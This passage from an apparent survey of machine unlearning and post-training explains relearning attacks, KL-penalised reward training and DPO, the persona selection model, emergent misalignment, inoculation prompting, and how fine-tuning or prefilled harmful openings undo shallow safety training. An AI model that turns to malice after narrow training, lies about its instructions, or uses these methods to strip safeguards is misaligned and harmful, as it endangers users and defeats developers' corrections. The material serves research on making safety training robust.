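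When BLADE removed a tenth of the TOFU benchmark's invented authors from a one-billion-parameter model, the model did as well on everything else as one never trained on them. The forgetting also withstood reworded questions and jailbreaks, but it held up less well when an attacker fine-tuned the model on the forget set. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues suspect that BLADE moves the weights just far enough to remove traces of the forgotten text, with no safety margin.

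Signs of this appeared before any attack. The corrected model gave the forgotten answers an average probability of 0.009, while the model that had never seen the authors gave them 0.116. So the corrected model avoided the answers more than ignorance would explain. BLADE also leaves the original weights frozen and trains a small set of added ones, about 0.2% of the total in a model with 7 billion parameters. Switching these off restores the original model, which Toufikuzzaman and colleagues count as an advantage for developers who want to undo a correction. It also means that BLADE reweights what the model has learned rather than erasing it.

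### Adding a safety margin

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) tries to supply the missing margin. If the unlearning loss is low only at one precise setting of the weights, a small amount of retraining can undo the unlearning. SAM looks for a flat region, where the loss stays low even if the weights shift a little. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, write the goal as

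minimise over θ: [maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of Forget loss(θ + δ)] + λ × Retain loss(θ)

where θ stands for the weights, δ for an imagined attacker's change to them, ρ for the largest change allowed, and λ for how much the retain set counts. In each training step, SAM moves the weights a distance ρ in the direction that undoes the unlearning fastest, works out how to lower the loss from there, and applies that correction to the original weights. This is roughly the same as adding ρ times the length of the loss's gradient to the loss, so it penalises steep slopes.

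Fan and colleagues combined SAM with NPO on Zephyr 7B and retrained the model on a few texts from the forget set. The table shows its accuracy on the WMDP biology questions, where guessing gives about 25%:

| Retraining | NPO | NPO with SAM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 26% |
| 20 texts, once | 43% | 30% |
| 20 texts, three times | 63% | 41% |
| 60 texts, once | 63% | 55% |

SAM slowed relearning considerably, but retraining on 60 texts undid most of the benefit. SAM trains the model to withstand only small changes to its weights, up to a distance ρ, and a real attacker can change them more. Raising ρ doesn't solve this, because Fan and colleagues, who used 0.01, found that 0.1 interfered with the unlearning itself. SAM also lowered the MMLU score slightly, from 44% to 42%. Models unlearned with RMU scored 57%, but they were easier to retrain than the model with NPO and SAM.

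But Xiao and colleagues later found that SAM's benefits varied between settings and often came with losses in other abilities.

Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, suggest moving the weights much further. They worked with image classifiers small enough that they could also train a comparison model without the forgotten images. The forget set was 500 unusual pictures of aeroplanes. The comparison model recognised about half of them, and further training on the retain set didn't change that. Several unlearning methods also brought accuracy on the forget set down to about 50%, but training on the retain set, which contained none of those pictures, then raised it to nearly 100%.

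The methods that resisted this had generally moved the weights furthest from their original values. Siddiqui and colleagues therefore tried adding random noise to every weight and then repairing the model by training it on the retain set. After one pass through that set, accuracy on the forgotten pictures was 44%, rising to 61% after the relearning test. Ordinary training on the retain set with weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights, took 100 passes to get similar results, with 42% accuracy before the relearning test and 66% after it.

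The noise made the classifier less accurate on new images, where it scored 90% after the relearning test, compared with 93% for the model trained with weight decay. Among the methods the researchers compared, those that resisted relearning best had the lowest accuracy on new images. A related method that directly maximised the distance between the old and new weights stopped working when they applied it to a larger classifier with the same settings. TAR, a defence that had succeeded with language models, did not protect the image classifiers, so results from one kind of model may not carry over to the other.

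*Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) describes a similar method that repeatedly mixes the weights with random ones until they resemble those of an untrained network. Adding noise damages everything the model has learned, and the repair restores only what the retain set covers. That may be acceptable for a classifier with ten categories, but the rude model would need a retain set covering almost everything it learned in pretraining.

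### Choosing what to change

Another approach is to make changes that retraining reverses slowly. Xiao and colleagues had found that unlearning mostly moves activations along a few dominant directions, where retraining easily moves them back. Their method, minor component unlearning (MCU), removes those directions from the activations before calculating the unlearning loss:

P(h) = h − Σ ⟨h, vₖ⟩ vₖ

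Here h is the list of activations for a token, the vₖ are the average direction and the leading principal components, and ⟨h, vₖ⟩ measures how far h extends along vₖ. The loss uses P(h), which contains only the minor components of h, so changing h along the dominant directions does little to lower the loss.

The researchers combined MCU with two existing techniques. One, called MLP Breaking, pushes the outputs of some of the network's layers away from their original directions. The other, CIR, removes dominant directions from the gradient before each update to the weights. They then used Deeb and Roger's test, retraining Llama 3.1 8B on some of the facts and testing it on others:

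| Facts (original accuracy) | Method | After unlearning | After retraining | MMLU (originally 65.1%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer security (58%) | MLP Breaking | 27% | 56% | 61.8% |
| | with CIR | 20% | 37% | 65.0% |
| | with CIR and MCU | 26% | 32% | 64.7% |
| Biology (64%) | MLP Breaking | 30% | 59% | 58.7% |
| | with CIR | 22% | 30% | 64.8% |
| | with CIR and MCU | 23% | 26% | 64.5% |
| Years (68%) | MLP Breaking | 27% | 52% | 60.8% |
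| | with CIR | 33% | 39% | 64.6% |
| | with CIR and MCU | 26% | 31% | 63.8% |

After retraining, the model does little better than guessing, and its general knowledge is nearly intact. Most of the improvement comes from CIR, though. For computer security, adding MCU to MLP Breaking without CIR lowered accuracy after retraining only from 56% to 52%. MCU can also make the result worse. When the researchers removed only two directions for the biology questions, accuracy after retraining was 37%, compared with 30% without MCU. Removing between 4 and 32 directions gave 24% to 26%.

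Jung, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *One-Point Contraction*, target the features that an image classifier calculates just before its final decision. They first tested 14 other unlearning methods by fitting a linear map from each unlearned model's features back to those of the original model, using images outside the forget set. The map restored accuracy on the forgotten images to within 5% to 15% of the original. Evidently, these methods had distorted the features in a way that a linear map could reverse.

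One-point contraction instead shrinks the features of every forgotten image towards zero and leaves those of other images unchanged. If all the forgotten images have the same features, no map can separate them, and the classifier's predictions for them become as uncertain as possible. Jung and colleagues report that the method resisted both the linear map and relearning, with no loss of accuracy on retained or new images. They also applied it to a model that generates pictures. A separate classifier labelled about 96% of the model's aeroplanes as aeroplanes before the correction and almost none afterwards. The picture quality score, where lower is better, rose only slightly, from 15.7 to 16.1.

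A network has to distinguish the forgotten images from all the others to map them to one point. The same method applied to insults might leave a model able to detect that a text was insulting but unable to identify the kind of insult or explain why it might hurt.

### Unlearning in layers

Retraining on a few facts may restore many others because a single mechanism suppresses them all. In *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) try to create several mechanisms instead. They divide the forget set into parts, such as A, B and C. The model first unlearns A while training protects B and C, then unlearns A and B while training protects C, and finally unlearns all three. The first stage can't rely on a mechanism that suppresses all three parts, because the model still has to answer questions about B and C.

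If layered unlearning works, retraining on C removes only the suppression that covers C, and A stays hidden behind the mechanism from the first stage. In a small artificial classifier with two parts, retraining on B after ordinary unlearning raised accuracy on A from 2% to 93%. After layered unlearning, the same retraining raised it only from 1% to 30%. Layering did not protect B from retraining on A, which raised accuracy on B to 96%.

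Qian and colleagues found the same one-way barrier when they used RMU on Zephyr 7B. The table shows accuracy on the WMDP questions after an attacker retrained the model on one part, using either multiple-choice questions or ordinary text:

| Retrained on | Tested on | RMU, questions | Layered RMU, questions | RMU, text | Layered RMU, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | A | 43% | 26% | 50% | 36% |
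| B | A | 41% | 31% | 48% | 44% |
| A | C | 45% | 50% | 49% | 54% |

An attacker who had only C could recover almost nothing about A from questions, but did better with ordinary text. An attacker who had A recovered slightly more about C than they would have without layering. A developer could put the most dangerous facts in A, but that helps only if attackers don't already have some of them. Layering also takes more computation and careful tuning, and the number of pairs of parts the model must tell apart grows quickly as the developer adds parts. Qian and colleagues accepted models that had lost up to 10% of their accuracy on the retain set, so these figures don't show that layering does little harm to the model's other abilities.

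### Distillation into a fresh network

All of these methods start from weights that contain the unwanted content. Distillation can avoid this. It trains a student network to copy the probabilities that a teacher network assigns to each possible next token. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) first suppress a skill in the teacher, then train a student that starts from random weights.

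They tested this on two skills. They trained a model with 100 million parameters on a billion tokens each of English and Korean, then tried to remove the Korean. They trained another model on arithmetic, then tried to remove multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction. For each test, they also trained a comparison model without the unwanted material.

Their first experiment shows why matching behaviour isn't enough. The teacher was the comparison model, which had never learned the unwanted skill. One student started as the original model, which had the skill, and the other started from random weights. Both learned to match the teacher almost perfectly. The researchers then trained the teacher and both students on the unwanted skill for up to 500 steps. At every learning rate they tried, the student that started as the original model relearned the skill quickly, while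 the one that started from random weights learned it about as slowly as the teacher.

The training loss helps to explain the difference. For each token, it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

Σ P(w) × log(P(w) / Q(w))

where P(w) is the probability the teacher gives to a possible next token w, and Q(w) is the student's. The sum is zero when the two agree, and training then has no reason to change anything else. A student that already knows Korean can reach zero by learning not to use it. A student with random weights has no Korean to hide, and it can learn only what the teacher's probabilities reveal. If the teacher's predictions about Korean text are uninformative, copying them doesn't teach the student Korean.

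A developer who wants to remove a skill usually has no such comparison model, so Lee and colleagues also used teachers they had corrected with gradient difference, RMU or a method that maximises uncertainty. Distillation slowed relearning for all three, in some cases almost to the speed of the comparison model. It worked less well with poor teachers, such as the RMU teacher for arithmetic, which still got 6.8% of the unwanted problems right and only 62% of the wanted ones, compared with 1.3% and 80% for the teacher trained to be uncertain.

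Training a student from random weights costs about as much as training a new model. Lee and colleagues reduced the cost with a method called UNDO, which damages the corrected model instead of discarding it:

new weights = (1 − α) × corrected weights + α × β × random noise

An α of 0 leaves the model unchanged, while setting both α and β to 1 makes the student start from scratch. The experiments used a β of 0.1 and values of α from 0.1 to 0.8. Distillation from the corrected model into its damaged copy continued until the copy had regained at least 95% of the teacher's performance on the wanted material or had seen all the pretraining data once. More damage made the student slower to relearn the unwanted material, but repairing it took more compute. An α of 0.2 already helped noticeably for Korean, whereas arithmetic needed about 0.55.

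At its strongest setting, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model trained on perfectly filtered data, while using 60% to 80% as much computation. It also requires the developer to label only about 0.01% of the pretraining data, while filtering requires checking all of it. In the same experiments, SAM became less resistant as retraining increased from 40 to 500 steps, and UNDO was more resistant than SAM throughout.

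The evidence from a more realistic model is weaker. When Lee and colleagues used UNDO to remove the hazardous knowledge in WMDP from Gemma 2 2B, the model resisted relearning better than after ordinary unlearning, but its MMLU score fell by 4.88% on average. Other methods offered a similar balance between resistance and general knowledge. Lee and colleagues blame the short repair, which used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining. This is plausible, since the small models had much longer repairs, but Lee and colleagues didn't test a longer repair on Gemma. Developers who already distil large models into cheaper ones could apply unlearning first at little extra cost.

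### Would any of this work on a habit?

None of these experiments tried to remove a disposition. The tests of SAM, MCU and layered unlearning targeted facts, mostly hazardous ones. Siddiqui and colleagues removed individual images, while Jung and colleagues worked with images and a whole category of picture. Lee and colleagues came closest, but they targeted the skills of speaking Korean and multiplying.

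If a developer distilled the rude model into a student model, the result would depend on the teacher's outputs. The student would learn what insults are from a teacher that never insults anyone but explains insults when asked. It wouldn't be able to recognise an insult if the teacher acted as if it had never encountered one. The student might also inherit a slight tendency to be rude, since it copies the teacher's probabilities and not just its most likely replies.

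Qian and colleagues speculate that layers could also be used for values, by training a model first to be harmless but unhelpful, and then to be helpful while protecting its harmlessness. By analogy with the one-way barrier, making the model less helpful later should leave it harmless, but making it harmful should also make it less helpful. This would hinder an attacker who wanted a capable and harmful model, but nobody has tested whether the barrier would form between two such broad dispositions.

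### Damage to related knowledge

A single score for general knowledge can miss damage in one area. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) reports that unlearning does most harm to retained examples that the model represents similarly to the deleted ones. One method it analyses trains the model on random labels for the forget set, and the change carries over to other examples in proportion to how much their features overlap with the deleted examples' features. Extra training on the retain set doesn't fully solve this, so the paper recommends improving what the model learns from the forget set. *Unlearning's Blind Spots* also finds that unlearning in image models damages what is close to the target, and proposes a method to protect against this.

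BLADE had the same difficulty with language. In one benchmark, the forget and retain sets both consist of BBC news articles. Their similarity is 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1, based on word frequencies, with rarer words given more weight. The corrected model scored 0.55 on questions about the articles it was meant to forget, compared with 0.32 for a model that had never seen them. It also scored lower on the articles it was meant to retain, at 0.49 compared with 0.55. With the Harry Potter books, where the similarity was 0.39, BLADE removed far more and kept about the same share of the rest. When the researchers let it change all the weights in that test, the score for retained knowledge fell from 0.66 to 0.31.

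Yang and colleagues measured how much other knowledge is lost as the protection gets stronger. Their method adds a penalty to the unlearning loss that discourages neurons that merely suppress an answer. At a penalty weight of 0.0001, retraining easily brought the facts back. A weight of 0.001 made the model more resistant without a noticeable drop in accuracy. At 0.01, accuracy fell on facts outside both the forget set and the retain set, and at 1.0 it fell on the retain set too. A developer who checked only the retain set would have missed the drop at 0.01.

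### Expulsiveness or an engineering problem?

In belief revision, severe withdrawal avoids Recovery but is expulsive, so it can remove beliefs unrelated to the one a person gives up. Lasting unlearning seems to have a similar drawback. In Siddiqui and colleagues' comparison, the most resistant classifiers were the least accurate. Adding noise to every weight resembles severe withdrawal because it discards much more than its target. On this reading, erasing content that shares weights with other knowledge also erases some of that knowledge.

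Expulsiveness is a theorem about severe withdrawal, so no version of that method can avoid it. Nothing comparable has been proved for neural networks, and Lee and colleagues' comparison models are evidence against it. A network that has never seen Korean can still learn English, so there are weights that encode English but not Korean. It is hard to reach such weights with little compute from a model that has learned both, but methods have improved. In Xiao and colleagues' tests, MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU damaged general knowledge far less than RMU did, and retraining restored much less of what it had removed.

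For unrelated knowledge, then, the loss looks like an engineering problem, but even a perfect method may have to change related knowledge. *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?* (2026) proves, for a simple network, that deleting a small group of examples can change which feature training favours, so that a model retrained without them relies on a feature the original never learned. So if erasing means matching a model trained without the data, it can require adding a new feature. AGM contraction never adds anything, because the Inclusion postulate allows it only to remove beliefs.

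Expulsiveness applies to related and unrelated beliefs alike, whereas unlearning in a network tends to harm whatever the model represents similarly to the erased material. For insults, that would include teasing between friends, harsh but fair criticism, and reports from people who have been insulted.

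## How fine-tuning changes the weight of what a model has learned

Unlearning methods are designed to remove content but usually suppress it instead. Ordinary post-training is meant only to make some replies more likely and others less likely. For one common kind of post-training, a short calculation shows what perfect training would do to the probability of every reply.

### What a reward does to a probability

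To train a model on human preferences, developers often build a second model that scores replies by how much people would like them. They then fine-tune the language model to earn high scores. On its own, this goes too far. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that a model earns the highest average score by writing the single best-scoring reply every time, even if the scores measure human preferences perfectly. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model. For each prompt, training then maximises

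average reward − β × KL(π, π₀)

π₀(y) and π(y) are the probabilities of a reply y before and after training, and β sets how heavily change is penalized. KL is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ π(y) × log(π(y) / π₀(y)), which is positive unless the two models give every reply the same probability.

To find the best possible π, define a target

π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z

where r(y) is the reward, and Z is the sum of π₀(y) × exp(r(y) / β) over all replies, so that the new probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β log(π*(y) / π₀(y)) + β log Z. When this expression replaces the reward, π₀ cancels out, and the quantity to maximise becomes

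β log Z − β × KL(π, π*)

The first term doesn't depend on the new model, π. The second is zero if π equals π* and negative otherwise, so π* is the optimum. Under π*, each reply's probability is proportional to its old probability times exp(reward / β).

Suppose the rude model answers a clumsy question with an insult 20% of the time. Insults get a reward of −1, all other replies get 0, and β is 0.2. Since exp(−5) is about 0.0067, the insults' share shrinks from 0.20 to 0.00135, while the other replies keep their 0.80. Dividing by the total gives a new probability of about 0.0017. A lower β makes the correction stronger:

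| β | Probability of an insult after training | Roughly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.4% | 1 in 12 |
| 0.5 | 3.3% | 1 in 31 |
| 0.2 | 0.17% | 1 in 595 |
| 0.1 | 0.0011% | 1 in 88,000 |

No finite reward brings the probability of an insult to zero. If someone then trains the corrected model with a reward of +1 for insults and the same β, the probability returns to exactly 0.20. The formula also preserves the relative probabilities of replies that earn the same reward. If one insult was three times as likely as another before training, it still is afterwards, however rare both become.

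Korbak and colleagues contrast this with a rule that a chatbot must never curse. Under that rule, the target gives every reply containing a curse a probability of zero and keeps the relative probabilities of the other replies the same. No later reward could bring the cursing replies back, because zero times anything is zero. But a language model's final step gives every token at least a tiny probability, so training could only approach such a target.

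The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the old model as the prior and exp(reward / β) as the evidence. Korbak and colleagues stress that real training only approximates the result, so a correction can fail because the reward was wrong or because training never reached the target. The penalty may matter less than the formula suggests. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an explicit penalty often gives much the same result as stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance from the old one.

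### The same result from pairs of replies

Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same optimum without a separate reward model. It starts from a standard assumption about how people choose between two replies, in which the chance that someone prefers y₁ to y₂ is

σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + exp(−u))

With the rewards in the example, people would prefer a polite reply to an insult 73% of the time.

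Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, noticed that the rearranged formula for r(y) can replace the reward here. The awkward term β log Z is the same for both replies, so it disappears when one reward is subtracted from the other. For a preferred reply w and a rejected reply l, the loss is

−log σ(β log(π(w) / π₀(w)) − β log(π(l) / π₀(l)))

If people prefer the polite reply to the insult 73% of the time and β is 0.2, the average loss is lowest when training multiplies the ratio of the polite reply's probability to the insult's by about 148. Reward training changes the ratio by the same factor, exp(5). In tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found DPO at least as effective as standard reinforcement learning for controlling sentiment, summarising and conversing.

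The match is exact only under ideal conditions. If the people comparing replies always choose the polite one, no finite gap minimises the loss, and the insult's probability keeps falling until someone stops the training.

### Wrappers around old abilities

These formulas describe a model's outputs but not what happens inside the network. In GPT-2, DPO bypassed toxic content without removing it. Jain and colleagues, who trained models to stop writing plot twists, found something similar in simpler models that counted letters.

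One model learned in pretraining to count how often a given letter occurred in a string, from many examples for "a" and very few for "b". Fine-tuning then trained it to count only "b", using strings that often contained exactly one more "b" than "a", so the model could get the right answer by counting "a" and adding one.

The fine-tuned model seemed to have lost the ability to count "a"s, but when the researchers removed between 5 and 15 neurons, it counted them well again and did worse at the new task. Fine-tuning had made a small addition that transformed the output of the old ability, which the researchers call a wrapper. A linear probe could usually still recover the number of "a"s from the activations. Larger changes to the weights damaged the old ability more, but only when it was of little real use for the new task.

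Jain and colleagues also retrained the models to count "a". The old ability came back within 100 to 1,000 steps where it had been useful for the new task, and in about 3,000 where it had been less useful. A comparison model that had learned to count only "b" needed 4,500 steps and larger adjustments. The gap between 3,000 and 4,500 is modest, so the case for revival is strongest for abilities that the new task continued to use, as a courteous assistant uses much of what it knows about insults in order to avoid them.

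### Training examples as evidence about a character

It is harder to say what fine-tuning changes when it targets a disposition than to describe a wrapper that adds one to a count. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), researchers at Anthropic, which develops Claude, offer one answer in *The Persona Selection Model*. They build on the idea that post-training selects the assistant from among the personas a model learned in pretraining. To predict the effect of training on a prompt x and a reply y, they propose asking what sort of character would give that reply. Training on the example should make the assistant more like that character.

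Each example thus acts as evidence about who the assistant is. If h is a hypothesis about its character, then, roughly,

new probability of h ∝ old probability of h × probability that h would reply y to x

This formula has the same form as the one for rewards, with characters in place of replies. It implies that training on one narrow subject can change the model's behaviour on every other subject, because the same character answers all the questions.

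### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect they named emergent misalignment.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI reproduced the result and extended it to eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. For each subject they generated 6,000 questions, each with a correct, an obviously wrong and a subtly wrong answer. They tested the fine-tuned models on 44 unrelated prompts and counted replies as misaligned only if they showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Training on wrong answers in any subject produced broad misalignment, while training on correct answers did not.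 When asked for ways to make money quickly, one model trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones.

Later work has found the same effect. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three models fine-tuned on narrow medical, financial and sports data, using 168 prompts outside those subjects and eight replies to each. The models gave misaligned replies 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the time. The researchers also measured this reweighting directly by comparing fixed pairs of replies, one misaligned and one aligned. In nine of ten validation pairs, fine-tuning had made the misaligned reply more likely relative to the aligned one.

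An invented example shows how the persona selection model explains this. Suppose there are three hypotheses about the assistant, and it twice writes flawed code that nobody asked for:

| Character | At the start | Chance of writing the flawed code | After one example | After two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent and well-meaning | 90% | 1% | 26% | 1% |
| Careless | 9% | 20% | 51% | 36% |
| Malicious | 1% | 80% | 23% | 63% |

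After two examples, the malicious character is the most likely one, and it would also give malicious answers about money or politics.

The table also shows a weakness in the explanation. If careless and malicious programmers wrote such code equally often, the careless kind would remain nine times as likely as the malicious kind, and the theory would predict a sloppy assistant instead of an evil one. Nobody has measured these chances independently, so the theory could have explained either result.

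Other evidence suggests more directly that the characters come from pretraining. Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model, o3-mini, for bad answers. A reward is a number, with no malicious text to copy, yet the model became misaligned and sometimes mentioned adopting a "bad boy" persona in its written reasoning. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified the relevant persona before any harmful fine-tuning. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, traced such personas to web text about villains and domination. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's activations on a test question before fine-tuning could help predict how aligned its answer would be afterwards.

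If fine-tuning only raises the weight of a bad character, a little good evidence should lower it again. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of insecure code and trained it on secure code for 35 steps of four examples each. Misalignment fell to 0.1%, or to 0.5% when they used the same amount of correct health advice instead. But the model retrained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. The health advice had mainly restored the assistant's general character and left more of the specific habit of writing insecure code.

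### Inoculation prompting

If an example matters because of what it implies about the assistant, a developer can change its effect by changing the prompt. If the user in the table's example had asked for flawed code, perhaps for a lesson on security, all three characters would write it about equally often. The example then wouldn't favor any of them, and the probabilities would stay at 90%, 9% and 1%. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act, not to bully.

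Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, turned this into a training method. They add a short instruction to the training examples for the model to show the unwanted trait, then leave it out when people use the model. In one test, they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to maths questions, all written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training instruction was "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered ordinary prompts in English, often still in capitals. It answered in Spanish with normal capitalisation if the training instruction was about capitals instead.

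They then tried the method on emergent misalignment, using three sets of training data: insecure code, examples of cheating to score well on tasks, and expressions of odd tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. All three made GPT-4.1 misaligned to some degree. In each case, the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced the misalignment, though the models still learned the narrow behaviour.

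The third dataset is hard for the persona account to explain, since strange taste in music has no obvious connection to malice. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model nonetheless treats the examples as a sign of ill intent unless the instruction accounts for them. They also offer a more mechanical explanation, which is that an instruction asking for a trait makes the trait less surprising, so training changes the model's general behaviour less.

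The content of the instruction matters, since one that described the model as a writer of code but didn't mention any flaws had no effect. In another experiment, the researchers taught a smaller model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish and one called Alice writes in capitals. Afterwards, "You are Bob" worked about as well as a direct instruction to speak Spanish, but "You are Alice" was weaker than a direct instruction to use capitals.

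Inoculation doesn't erase what a model has learned, which is why Tan and colleagues contrast it with unlearning. Other prompts could easily bring the trait back, including a short statement about the security of the model's code. Inoculated models also gave misaligned answers without such a prompt, though very rarely. Their experiments cover only training on example replies, not reinforcement learning.

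The developer of the rude model could use inoculation to train on a customer-service archive whose answers are accurate but curt. If the training prompts tell the model to be curt, it might learn the answers without picking up the curt manner.

Marks and colleagues draw another lesson about choosing training examples. Suppose a developer wants the assistant to keep its instructions confidential. The assistant could claim to have none or decline to discuss them. Both replies keep the instructions secret, but the first is a lie, so training on it should make the assistant more willing to lie about other things. Similarly, a developer who taught courtesy through false praise might end up with a polite but dishonest model.

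### How much the persona account explains

Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is. At one extreme, the network is like a neutral simulator, and any goals belong to the characters it simulates. At the other, the network has its own goals and plays the assistant only when that serves them. In an intermediate case, post-training might add a simple mechanism that switches between characters, for instance to keep users engaged, even if none of the characters has that aim.

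They consider a strict version of the theory, in which fine-tuning only updates the model on evidence, and judge it too strong. They cite an experiment in which small models fine-tuned on hard chess puzzles appeared to gain new abilities. One argument for the theory is that post-training mostly draws out abilities a model already has, and they expect this argument to weaken as companies scale up post-training. They are unsure whether the theory itself will become less useful, and had not noticed this happening during 2025, when post-training grew substantially.

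Post-training can change how a model continues text outside the assistant's replies. In one test, researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user proposed a harmless task if a coin landed heads and a very harmful one if it landed tails. The model continued the user's message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the test, the base model typically gave the two outcomes about equal chances. The researchers don't think such observations settle which view is right.

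Besides shifting a model toward a different character, harmful fine-tuning may damage its ability to keep its characters distinct. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes a test in which researchers would fine-tune a model on harmful examples while training its other personas to keep answering questionnaires as before. If the assistant persona still became harmful while the others stayed distinct, reweighting alone would be enough to explain the change.

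### How easily later training undoes a correction

In practice, very little training can reverse a correction, although according to the reward formula this takes a reward as strong as the one that produced the correction. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, fine-tuned the chat version of Llama 2 7B on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers. The model complied with 1.5% of harmful test requests at first, 22% after two training steps, 76% after four and 88% after six.

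"Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep" traces the fragility of safety training to the first few words of a reply. Llama 2's chat version opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96% of its answers to harmful requests. On harmful answers, it differed from its base model most over the first few tokens and much less after that. When the researchers made the base model, which has no safety training, begin its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful answers fell from 69% to 2%. A model can therefore look safe even if training has changed little more than how its replies begin.

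The probability of a harmful reply is the probability of its first token times the probability of the rest given that token. If training makes the first factor tiny, the whole reply becomes unlikely even if the second factor stays close to 1. Anything that gets the model past the opening then exposes the old behaviour. When Qi and colleagues supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama 2 gave a harmful reply 42% of the time.

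Perfect reward training would change more than the opening of a reply, because the reward formula applies to continuations too. Suppose an uncorrected model, having begun a harmful reply, finishes it 99% of the time and turns back 1% of the time. With a reward of −1 for finishing and a β of 0.2, the ideal model would finish the reply only 40% of the time. Qi and colleagues explain why real training stops short of this. Once a model nearly always opens with a refusal, it almost never writes a harmful opening, so training has hardly any chance to penalise what would follow. DPO leaves a similar gap, because its loss depends on the probability of the whole reply, and a large change in the first token's probability can lower the loss as much as smaller changes throughout.

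Even harmless fine-tuning can undo safety training. The table shows how often two models complied with harmful requests after different kinds of fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, Llama 2 complied 1.5% of the time and Gemma 1.8%. The "protected" columns show the rates after fine-tuning with a modified loss that discourages changes to the first five tokens.

| Fine-tuning data | Llama 2 | Llama 2, protected | Gemma | Gemma, protected |
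|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 4.6% | 81.6% | 1.9% |
| Summaries of conversations | 23.4% | 3.2% | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 2.8% | 2.4% |
| Maths problems | 3.3% | 2.0% | 2.9% | 1.7% |

Gemma hardly changed after harmless training, so the accidental loss of safety varies widely between models. The protection works well and usually does little harm to performance, although Llama 2's accuracy on the maths problems was 37% with it and 42% without. But it works only if whoever fine-tunes the model uses the modified loss. A company that offers fine-tuning as a service can require this, but someone who has downloaded the weights can ignore it.

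Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, give a more general reason for the fragility. They compare a model to springs joined end to end, one for each dataset it has learned from. A larger dataset is a stiffer spring. When further training pulls on the model, each spring stretches in inverse proportion to its stiffness:

size of dataset × change in the model's fit to that dataset = the same amount for every dataset

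If the pretraining data is 10,000 times as large as the alignment data, a small disturbance should worsen the model's fit to the alignment data 10,000 times as much as its fit to the pretraining data. The model then drifts back towards its pretrained behaviour.

The theorem behind this treats the model as compressing all the datasets together, so the order of training doesn't matter. But a model sees the alignment data last, which should give that data extra influence. Still, Ji and colleagues report that experiments with several models fit the general pattern. Performance fell quickly until a model was back near its pretrained behaviour, then much more slowly. The effect was stronger in larger models and those with more pretraining data.

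The same fragility can help a developer when the bad behaviour was learned recently, as in emergent misalignment. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 bad examples made its general behaviour worse, and fewer than 200 good examples undid most of that change. The rude model, however, learned its insults in pretraining, so drift back towards its earlier behaviour would weaken the correction.

### Corrections that go deeper

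Qi and colleagues tried to deepen Llama 2's safety training with 256 examples in which a reply begins harmfully and then switches to a refusal. When the model was given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the rate of harmful replies fell from 42% to 2.8% with this training. With 40 tokens, the rate fell from 57% to 4.5%. The model's score on a general test of helpfulness dropped slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%.

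*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) extends the idea by doing preference training in stages, and measures how strongly this suppresses each token of an unsafe reply. Between positions 20 and 100, suppression averaged 9.0 across three models, compared with 3.3 for standard DPO. The models trained in stages were also better at resisting attacks that supply the start of a reply.

A model may already have the knowledge that a deeper correction needs. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) interrupted replies partway through with the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. Activations at that marker distinguished harmful from harmless replies much more clearly than activations at the reply's ordinary words did, and the distinction grew clearer the further a reply had gone. Evidently, the model could still recognise harm while writing something harmful, but that recognition had too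 little influence on the next word.

Shallow safety training resembles natural revision because it puts a refusal first but leaves harmful continuations as likely as before once the refusal is bypassed. Training on replies that break off and refuse partly resembles lexicographic revision because it makes refusal more likely after many different openings.

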